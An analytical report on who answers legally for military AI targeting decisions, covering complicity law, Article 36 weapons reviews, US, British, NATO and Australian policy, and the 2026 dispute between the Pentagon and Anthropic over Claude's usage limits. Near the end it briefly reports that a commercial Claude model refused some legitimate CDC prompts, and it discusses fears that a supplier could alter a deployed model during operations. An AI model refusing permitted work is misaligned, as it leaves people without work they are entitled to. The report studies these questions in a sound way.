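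Complicity fits developers better. The Rome Statute covers people who aid a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. Other international tribunals have required only knowledge. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B gas, because he knew that the SS was using it to kill people. By that standard, a developer who kept maintaining software after learning that an army was using it to pick out civilians would risk conviction, but one who shipped a badly calibrated model would not.

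Scharf and Bazzy draw on the ICC's 2014 conviction of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. The majority found him guilty as an accessory because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to a group that committed crimes in the village of Bogoro. They argue that similar reasoning could apply to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This reasoning is hard to apply to honest errors, because the group in Katanga's case meant to attack civilians and an honest error involves no such group.

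Roff proposes that acquisition officials, and not the commander, should face criminal liability if violations by an AI-enabled weapon they approved were objectively foreseeable. This would put pressure on the office that can demand better tests before anyone buys the system. But sparing the commander seems wrong, because some failures are foreseeable only to people who know the theatre. In the launcher example, the staff in the province were better placed than the programme office to know that launchers were rare.

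In the United States, product liability law has offered little to the victims of attacks, even though civil claims need no criminal intent. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and the companies that made the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that neither the government nor the manufacturers owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military used authorised force in combat. Courts have since disagreed about whether contractors are protected when they depart from military instructions.

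The government contractor defence can block American soldiers' lawsuits over defective equipment. The Supreme Court recognised this defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

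Under this defence, it matters legally who wrote a rule. A company has reason to want the ministry to specify the confidence threshold in detail, because it can then say that it built what the customer ordered. The defence is weaker if the company chose the threshold and officials only approved it. Because the defence includes a duty to warn, an integrator who knows that two "independent" confirmations on the display come from the same video could lose it by not saying so.

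European law may develop differently, because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but whether it could help the victims of a military strike is untested. Individual procurement officials face little risk of civil liability, at least in the United States. When someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, the government generally replaces the employee as defendant, and it keeps its immunity for combat activities in wartime.

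### What the state answers for

The state answers for unlawful strikes by its forces, whoever wrote the rule, even if a company set the threshold. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that this applies even when an autonomous system carries out the attack, so lawyers need not prove that the state controlled the system, as they would have to for a private group. Attribution is easier still with decision support, because an officer approved the strike.

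A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the error was reasonable, the state may not have breached an obligation, even if civilians died. But the duty to verify falls on planners as well as on the officer who approves. An armed force that deploys a classifier without asking how often its flags are right in the province where it will be used has failed to take a feasible precaution. The state can then be responsible for a bad rule for acting on those flags, even if the approving officer acted reasonably.

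In a coalition, each state answers for its own forces. Australia would answer for the strike at 0247. The ally that supplied the model could answer separately for assisting it if the strike was unlawful and the ally knew the circumstances that made it so.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have repeatedly affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Victims still find it hard to get compensation from a state, since they usually depend on their own government to bring a claim or on the attacker to offer payment. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would address the accountability gap around autonomous weapons by holding states liable instead of individuals. The same approach would suit the lorry case, in which a family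 suffered a serious wrong but no individual had the mental state required for a crime.

### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

The responsibility-gap argument, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) traces to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, goes beyond the gaps in any particular statute. It holds that people are responsible for what they can foresee and control, and that nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning system will do, so some of the harm it causes may be nobody's responsibility. With decision support, a person approves the action, but a weaker form of the argument still applies. That person may not be able to understand why the system produced its output. Blanchard and Bruun also describe a "many hands problem", in which so many people shaped the system's behaviour that it is hard to say whose decision it reflects.

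Filler rejects the argument and attributes any gap to deliberate or negligent institutional choice. Filler argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a system that logs the information it used can leave a better record than a tired officer's memory. Filler is more worried that leaders will use confidence scores and validation procedures as a "moral car wash", so that killing feels technically authorised and nobody feels they chose it. Filler's reply answers the problem of opacity fairly well but is less convincing about officers who had no real choice.

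Devitt (2022) concentrates on those officers. Militaries tend to blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whose institution puts them in a position where they cannot fulfil the responsibility it gives them. A person deserves blame only if they were aware of the situation, were able to intervene and had agency over the decision. Someone who was misinformed is not to blame, unless they kept themselves ignorant. Devitt still expects society to punish operators after an incident, while the people who create and maintain the system face little accountability.

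Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, describes an extreme case in which a ship's defences must engage 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds. They keep firing only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is formally in control but cannot judge any of the engagements. Simpson calls it exploitative for a military to put someone in that position so that it can hold an individual liable and avoid corporate responsibility.

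Simpson extends the argument to commanders. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times, and the move helped it win the game. Military systems may similarly be most valuable when they recommend something no staff officer would propose. A commander cannot assess such a plan by the usual principles and can only consider how reliable the system is in general. The bodies that procured and authorised the system are responsible for establishing its reliability. A commander who follows their guidance is therefore not to blame for a bad result, and responsibility passes to those bodies. Simpson allows that sometimes nobody will be blameworthy, because the system's expected benefits justified the risk.

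This works better for plans than for identifying targets, because an officer who doubts that a vehicle is a launcher can look at the video or ask for another sensor. Simpson also leaves commanders to confirm that the context suits the system, and seems to treat this as a small task. The launcher example suggests that it can be most of what they have to do.

Commanders also remain responsible when they refuse to use AI. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process, when a rigorously constrained AI system would spare civilians, accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent. Simpson thinks commanders have a duty to follow a system's recommendations if their military knows that doing so achieves the objective better and at less risk to their own personnel and civilians. The law also supports using AI in such cases, because a tool that makes verification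 more accurate may be a feasible precaution.

The argument depends on knowing that the tool is better in the conditions at hand. Filler also holds that a simple, predictable system can be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. These positions are compatible only if someone has tested the tool where forces will use it. Without that evidence, a commander who declines the tool is being careful, because adopting it would risk other people's lives on an unproven system.

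### Whether the person who answers must write the rule

It seems reasonable that whoever answers for a strike should also set the rule behind it. Blaming people for what they cannot control is unfair, and people who will bear the consequences of a rule have a reason to write it carefully. Separating the two roles also lets an institution write a bad rule and leave the blame with the person who approved the strike.

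Commanders already answer for attacks that rest on engineers' tables of weapon effects and their superiors' rules of engagement. Article 57 obliges them to verify the target and to call off an unlawful attack, but not to write the procedure for acting on a model's output. Requiring them to write it could increase the danger to civilians, because few commanders have the data to estimate a model's error rate, and one under pressure to produce results might lower the threshold for acting on its output. The officer, the superior and the state also cannot each write the rule, though all three may answer for the same strike in different ways.

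The person who answers in law needs enough knowledge to recognise when the rule is failing and enough power to reject what it produces. The knowledge includes what the score measures, where the developer tested the model, which errors are common, and how old and how independent the data are. The power includes the authority and time to refuse a recommendation, demand another check and suspend the system. An officer who must justify every refusal to a superior who counts targets has less power than the written procedure suggests.

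The person who can stop a strike is often not the person who knows the model's limits. The commander at 0247 could refuse the strike but did not know what standard the 0.94 was based on. An engineer at the company may know that the model fails in winter but have no way to stop a strike in January. Telling the commander what the engineer knows is usually more practical than asking the commander to design the threshold.

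Rejecting an output also leaves the rule in place. If the commander turns down one recommendation because the data are stale, the next unit will get the same kind of recommendation under the same limit on data age. Somebody with the authority to change the rule has to collect such refusals and work out whether the rule is at fault. If that person ignores the refusals and a later strike kills civilians, the officer who approved it may have acted reasonably, and the failure lies with the person who kept the rule. As the law stands, that person would more likely face a disciplinary board than a criminal court.

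## What military policies and legal reviews assign to each office

A military AI policy should identify who sets, approves and may change a decision-validity rule, so that anyone who wants to change a bad rule knows which office can do it. Most published policies do not provide this information. They require commanders to use judgement and developers to test their products, but do not specify who decides that a score of 0.94 is high enough to act on.

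### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is unusually specific about how it divides work among offices. Its central requirement is that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

| Office | Task under the 2023 text | What the task leaves open |
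|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons | When a single detection is good enough to act on |
| Director of operational test and evaluation | Oversees standards for realistic testing, including tests after a change | How accurate a system must be in a particular theatre |
| Military departments | Design the weapon, train operators, write tactics and procedures, arrange legal reviews | Whether a confidence limit belongs in the software or in the procedures |
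| Combatant commanders, who run operations | Use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval | Whether they may tighten or loosen a limit within those bounds |
| Under secretary for policy, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a third senior official | Approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | Limits for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected |

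The minimum thresholds in the first row concern the reliability of a type of weapon. A weapon that engages the wrong target once in 1,000 attempts might meet such a threshold, but its operators would still need a rule for what to do with a blurred picture of a lorry. The tactics and procedures would most likely contain that rule, but the directive does not require them to. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but it does not specify who decides what is acceptable.

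The directive covers decision-support software only if it is part of a weapon system. Its category of semi-autonomous weapons includes those whose software finds possible targets, alerts an operator to them and ranks the ones selected, provided the operator chooses what to engage. Targeting software inside a missile battery therefore falls under the directive, while the same software on a laptop in a headquarters probably does not. Maven is harder to classify because it sends fire orders to artillery units. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether guns need Maven in that sense.

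If the directive covered Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon, Maven would need testing, training and legal review but would be exempt from approval by the three senior officials.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Later changes to any weapon under the directive also need tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. If a unit lowers its confidence limit from 0.95 to 0.90, for example, testers should examine the change if the limit counts as part of the software, but they might never hear of it if the limit counts as a setting that operators may adjust.

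In 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive has no rule on how long a selection stays valid, so it is unclear under the 2023 definitions whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one based on the original selection. The article also notes that AI now advises on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon, which poses a problem for a policy built around the weapon system.

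### What Congress has added

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 may be more relevant to decision support, because its provisions concern AI models wherever the Pentagon uses them. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that the act directs the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing models and to set up senior governance for advanced AI. A standard assessment could give every commander comparable calibration figures. The score a unit should require would still depend on how its superiors weigh a wrong strike against a missed one. Oktenli also objects more broadly that American policy demands human judgement without providing a mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before a system acts.

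A Senate committee finished a draft act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June that would go further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to record target-selection data and logic, and create a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators could use these records to find out which limit a strike had relied on, and a pattern of near misses could show that the limit was wrong. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testers responsible for ensuring that systems work against an enemy who adapts. In the same year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

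### British, NATO and Australian policies

Britain's main text is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI in defence. The Cove cites version 1.1, of November 2024, for the British standard of "appropriate human oversight". JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisations apply the ministry's ethical principles to AI. A critic of a rule could write to one of these officers, but an officer who oversees AI across a whole organisation seems unlikely to choose the confidence limit for one tool in one theatre.

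NATO adopted its principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, through NATO or national certification. NATO can do little more without its members' consent, because each member keeps its own rules on the use of force. Even if NATO certification established what a model does well, the 32 member governments could still set different scores for acting on its outputs.

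Australia published its policy settings in March 2026. They require lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls, and they expressly commit the armed forces to Article 36 reviews. The Cove considers this the right policy but cites an analysis on the commentary site The Conversation that found it lacked detail on implementation. The Cove argues that the missing standard on AI recommendations belongs in the existing doctrine on targeting and the law of armed conflict.

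The American, British and NATO phrases are similar enough that an officer could satisfy all of them at once. The Australian commander did so at 0247 by exercising judgement, taking care and providing human oversight, but did not know who had decided that 0.94 was enough.

### Collateral damage estimation as a precedent

Armed forces already divide authority over collateral damage estimation, the procedure planners use to predict the harm a strike will do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. In the United States, a joint technical group on munitions effectiveness uses tests and physical models to maintain tables of how far each weapon's blast and fragments are dangerous. A 2009 instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out how trained analysts must use those tables.

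The analyst works through up to five levels. At the first, the analyst checks the target's identity and looks for civilian or protected objects within the danger area. The next three levels narrow that area based on the target's size, the type of weapon, and refinements such as the fuze or the direction of attack. The analyst can stop as soon as a level yields a low damage estimate. If the estimate is still high after four levels, the analyst uses the fifth to predict casualties from the number of people likely to be in each type of building at that time of day.

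Political leaders or senior commanders set the casualty level above which a strike needs their approval. Below that level, the commander in charge of the operation decides, with a lawyer's advice, whether the expected harm would be excessive. The analyst who estimates the harm does not decide what to do with the result. A commander who dislikes an estimate can choose a smaller bomb, strike at a different hour or ask for higher approval, but cannot edit the tables.

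This is a good model for action thresholds in one respect. People who know the physics maintain the method, and people who answer to the public set the level of risk. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a technical body would publish a classifier's error rates, a senior authority would decide which combinations of risk need its approval, and a commander would decide on individual strikes.

A classifier's performance is harder to tabulate than a bomb's effects, however. A bomb's fragments fly about as far in one province as in the next, but the share of a classifier's flags that are correct can fall by half when launchers become rarer. The technical body would have to issue figures for each theatre and revise them when the enemy changed its camouflage. It would also have to account for misidentified targets, which collateral damage estimation leaves out because it takes the target's identity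 as given and counts only the civilians around it. If a classifier flags a family's lorry on an empty road as a launcher, the estimate may be zero because it omits the family.

Approval by a higher authority can also become routine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them, The New York Times reported that July. This is weak evidence that senior officials were checking the proposals, though the requirement may have discouraged commanders from proposing other strikes.

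### How an Article 36 review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. The protocol does not set a review procedure or require states to publish their findings. A typical review has five steps and is broadly in line with guidance the ICRC issued in 2006.

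1. The reviewer decides whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and whether it is new to that state. A second-hand or substantially modified weapon can count as new.
2. The office that is buying or developing the item supplies a technical description, test results and an account of how forces will use it.
3. The reviewer checks whether a treaty or a customary rule specifically bans or restricts that kind of weapon, as one treaty bans blinding lasers.
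4. The reviewer applies the general rules. These forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that forces cannot direct at a military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
5. The reviewer reports whether the expected use would be lawful. The finding may clear the item, reject it or clear it subject to conditions.

Reviewing a classifier mostly means assessing its accuracy, whereas reviewing an ordinary rifle cartridge mostly means assessing the wounds it causes. The classifier's reviewer depends heavily on the information supplied in the second step. Even if 99% of flags were right in testing, half could be wrong in a particular province. The reviewer would need the error rates, the expected base rate and the procedure for checking a flag before anyone fires.

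Reviewers come closest to writing a decision-validity rule at the fifth step. They could clear a classifier on condition that a second, independent sensor confirms each detection, or that forces use it only in open country. Such conditions limit the rule, and other officials then have to choose a threshold within those limits.

The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the acquisition or modification of any weapon it covers. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a second review before fielding.

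### Whether decision support needs a review

States have not agreed whether Article 36 covers decision support. Klonowska, an international-law researcher, argues that it should cover some systems. According to Trabucco and Larsen's summary, Klonowska would ask whether a system could make it harder for the state to obey the law of armed conflict, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it supplies intelligence a commander can act on rather than merely presenting information, and whether it is meant to contribute to harm on the battlefield. A program that picks vehicles out of satellite pictures and ranks them for attack meets all four criteria, while one that only stores the pictures fails at least the third.

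The ICRC reaches a similar result from the treaty's wording. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it holds that decision support built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that decision support influencing how forces use weapons is a "method". The Cove associates the Australian lawyer Damian Copeland with the view that AI can be a method of warfare. The "method" label is useful because it lets the reviewer examine the software together with the procedure around it, including how many recommendations each officer must handle in an hour.

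Trabucco and Larsen object that Klonowska overlooks procurement. Armed forces already put new systems through long and demanding acquisition procedures, and software that uses machine learning would undergo extensive testing for its intended use. These procedures could include a legal review designed for AI that is not a weapon. Scope is also a problem, because maps, radios and spreadsheets influence how forces use weapons too, and a review office with a handful of lawyers cannot examine all of them.

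Klonowska's questions mostly solve the problem of scope because they distinguish software that nominates targets from tools such as spreadsheets. The procurement argument is stronger on accuracy than on law. Testers can establish that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of lorries, but they have no reason to ask whether an officer who relies on that flag has done everything feasible to verify the target. If a ministry adds a lawyer who does ask, as Trabucco and Larsen suggest, the two sides recommend much the same work. They still differ about what happens when a ministry is in a hurry, because it can waive its own procurement rules but not a treaty.

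A review would not catch everything in either case. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israeli forces used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed an Article 36 review. They attribute the problem mainly to how forces used the systems within the targeting cycle, at a speed and scale that strained compliance with the law, rather than to the design. A reviewer who looked only at the software would have found little to object to. This is a reason to review decision support as a method, with its staffing and time limits written into the description of expected use. If a unit later abandons those limits, its practice no longer matches the use that the review cleared.

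### When a changed model needs a new review

The argument for repeating legal reviews is that software changes after a lawyer has cleared it. Khachatryan argues in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that a one-time review loses much of its meaning for opaque systems, and proposes recurring reviews, each signed by legal, technical and operational authorities. Australia's policy commits it to a review at acquisition, and The Cove calls for another whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system.

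Even an apparent improvement can matter legally. In the province where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, about 48% of flags are right for the classifier that finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. If the developer retrains it so that it finds 95% of launchers but wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, it will flag 95 launchers and 198 others among 10,000 vehicles, so only about 32% of its flags will be right. The developer could fairly advertise the new version as better at finding launchers, but a lawyer who had cleared the old version with one confirming check might well want two for the new one.

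Engineers working beside a targeting staff may change a model every week, but a full legal review can take months. If every change needed a full review, lawyers would be examining versions the staff had stopped using, or the staff would go without corrections that protect civilians. A fix for a model that confuses ambulances with troop carriers, for example, should not have to wait for a full review.

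The American directive's rule for when a system needs a new senior review suggests a compromise. A state could approve a system within stated bounds, such as a list of target types, a kind of terrain and maximum error rates on a fixed set of test images. Testers would measure every new version, and a lawyer would review it again only if it fell outside the bounds. Replacing the model should always require another legal review, because the new model may make quite different mistakes that the old test results don't cover.

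Tying new legal reviews to software versions would still miss changes in how a system is used. Assaad and Dorsey think that a shift like Maven's, from video analysis to targeting, calls for a fresh review. Operators can make such a shift without changing the software. The unit's own officers are best placed to notice it, so a re-review rule has to specify when they, as well as the engineers, should call the lawyers.

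### Athena AI, a system designed with lawyers

The Australian company that developed Athena AI, a decision-support tool, brought in weapons-review lawyers early. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tool looks for people and objects that forces must not attack. The tool's classifier alerts the operator when it detects non-combatants, protected symbols, or signs of surrender or injury.

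The work began with scenarios from a former military legal officer, each involving a hard decision based on limited intelligence. In workshops, lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and human-factors specialists then discussed how software might help people apply the law and the rules of engagement. The workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons-review experts. A separate risk matrix records who must deal with each ethical risk and by when. Developers can trace each network back to its training data and test results, and operators can see its confidence levels and the estimated probability of blast damage.

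Roberson and colleagues observe that Article 36 reviews typically come late in acquisition, when little can be redesigned. Athena's method gives the eventual reviewer a documented system and the developer early warning of objections. It also partly addresses the re-review problem, since the lawyers return twice a year whether or not anyone has announced a change.

The account is limited as evidence because people from the company and from the government-funded centre that worked with it helped write it, and it gives no error rates. The developer still has to set the confidence level at which the classifier warns that a soldier is surrendering. A low threshold produces many false alarms, which operators may learn to ignore, while a high one misses some surrenders. An operator under pressure could then take the absence of a warning as permission to fire. Athena leaves legal and ethical responsibility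 with people and calls for training in when to cross-check its output, so somebody in the armed forces still has to write that training and decide how operators should interpret the absence of a warning.

### What each lawyer can see and stop

The lawyer who reviews a system seldom sees the same evidence as the lawyer who advises on an attack. The reviewer sees technical descriptions, test reports and the intended use, perhaps years before the system enters combat, and cannot know what the enemy will disguise as a lorry or how tired the staff will be.

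Article 82 of the protocol obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. An adviser on a particular attack typically sees the images, the intelligence summary, the collateral damage estimate and the rules of engagement. The adviser may also see the model's confidence score, but usually not the test report behind it. In The Cove, the legal officer has thirty seconds at 0247. That is enough time to ask whether anything besides the model supports the identification, but not to investigate how the developer calibrated the score.

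Weapons reviewers and operational legal advisers also differ in their power to block a decision. Whether a negative Article 36 finding binds the ministry depends on national rules. Where a state forbids its forces to field a weapon without legal clearance, the reviewer has close to a veto, although a minister may be able to overrule it. An operational legal adviser normally has no veto. The commander decides and may go ahead against legal advice, but risks having to explain that decision to an investigator later. An adviser who believes an attack is unlawful can take the matter to a more senior lawyer if there is time. Israel is an exception because its armed forces treat their legal corps' findings on lawfulness as binding. In coalitions, states often appoint a "red card holder", an officer who can keep national forces out of a strike that their own law or policy forbids.

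Neither the legal reviewer nor the lawyer advising on an attack normally sets the threshold. The reviewer assesses whether the expected use would be lawful, and a range of thresholds may meet that test. Choosing within that range is a policy decision about how many launchers to miss in order to spare a lorry. By the time the lawyer advises on an attack, the threshold is already in the software. Setting it would also take away some of either lawyer's independence, because a lawyer who had chosen 0.90 would later be judging the results of that choice.

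Operational lawyers can also act earlier, when they help draft rules of engagement and related orders. They can insist that these orders require corroboration or name the officer who must approve a doubtful case. To do this, they need to know what conditions the legal reviewer set. If a reviewer cleared a classifier only for open country, but that finding stays in a classified file at the ministry, a lawyer advising on an operation in a city may not know about the limit.

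The system in The Cove's scenario belongs to an ally, and Australia did not develop or buy it, so it is unclear whether Australia had to review it. If Australian officers routinely act on a tool's recommendations, Australia seems to have "adopted" it as a method of warfare. Otherwise, a state could avoid the duty to review a system by borrowing it instead of buying it.

### International texts on the life cycle

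On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that international humanitarian law applies at every stage of the life cycle of military AI. Khachatryan reads it as a call for safeguards that keep human judgement and control at the centre of military decisions. The resolution matters for decision-validity rules because developers and officials settle many of them long before an attack, when they select training data or accept test results. But it isn't binding, and it leaves each state to decide which official is responsible for each stage.

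The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 comes a little closer to naming an office by saying that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI with high-consequence applications. It also says that states should test systems across their life cycles. The declaration is not legally binding. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles that affirm human responsibility and encourage clear chains of command, but the United States and China did not.

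Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone on for longer, but their mandate concerns weapons that select and engage targets without intervention, so a standard agreed there might not cover a tool that only recommends. The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, issued a joint statement in September 2025 in favour of "meaningful human control".

Blanchard and Bruun found in June 2025 that no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision support, and they described three options. States could add it to the talks on autonomous weapons. This would draw on a decade of expertise but would probably cover only the systems that most resemble weapons. They could start a separate process, which would take more time and might produce conflicting rules. Or they could rely on general principles for military AI, which would be flexible but less detailed. A separate process seems the most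 likely to address questions such as who may change a threshold, because negotiators would not first have to argue about whether the system is a weapon.

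## Supply contracts and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can influence the rules for acting on military AI outputs even where official policy gives it no role in writing those rules. It can do this through the contract, the product and later changes to the product. This influence matters less if the buyer can see and undo it.

| What the supplier controls | How it could affect a rule | What the buyer can usually inspect or change |
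|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The contract bars the software from engaging targets without a person's approval | Can read all the terms and negotiate them before signing |
| Training and refusals | The model declines some questions, or sounds surer than it should | Can test the behaviour, but seldom change it without the developer |
| Default settings | The screen hides detections that score below 0.80 | Can change them if the supplier documents them and makes them adjustable |
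| Ranking algorithm | The aircraft that can strike soonest appears at the top of the list | Can see the order, but needs access to the code or documentation to see the reasons for it |
| Interface | A detection appears without the age of the image | Can see what is on the screen, but may not notice what is missing |
| Updates | A new version flags more lorries as launchers | Can test a version and reject it, if the old one remains usable |

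Maven draws a yellow box around each potential target on screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, an algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for the strike. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. If the quickest option came first, a hurried officer might choose it before looking at the data on nearby civilians, which is available in the same interface. The ranking would then have influenced the choice without the officer breaking any rule.

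Much of what is publicly known about a developer's control over a model after delivery comes from a lawsuit over Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes Claude Gov, a version for national-security users. Anthropic influences Claude Gov's behaviour through training. The usage policy is only a contractual promise, because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or see what the Pentagon asks the model. Anthropic also cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so it has to train a replacement to change the model's behaviour.

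The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and a baseline. These tests can easily find refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An answer that leaves out a reason for doubt is harder to detect, because the testers must already know what it should have mentioned.

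### From the July 2025 contract to the break

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work came to allow the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

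That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

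Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft terms from December to March. Amodei wrote that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

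Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that invoking the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

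Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "we are very close here".

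Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, it would worry commanders. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought restrictions on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

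Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### The rulings of 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that statute in California. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers acts by "any person". Challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

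On 26 March Lin suspended the president's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, which it agreed to hear quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

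On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and denied it a hearing beforehand. Lin also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover an open disagreement about contract terms. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

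On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The ruling kept Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain even though Anthropic had won in California.

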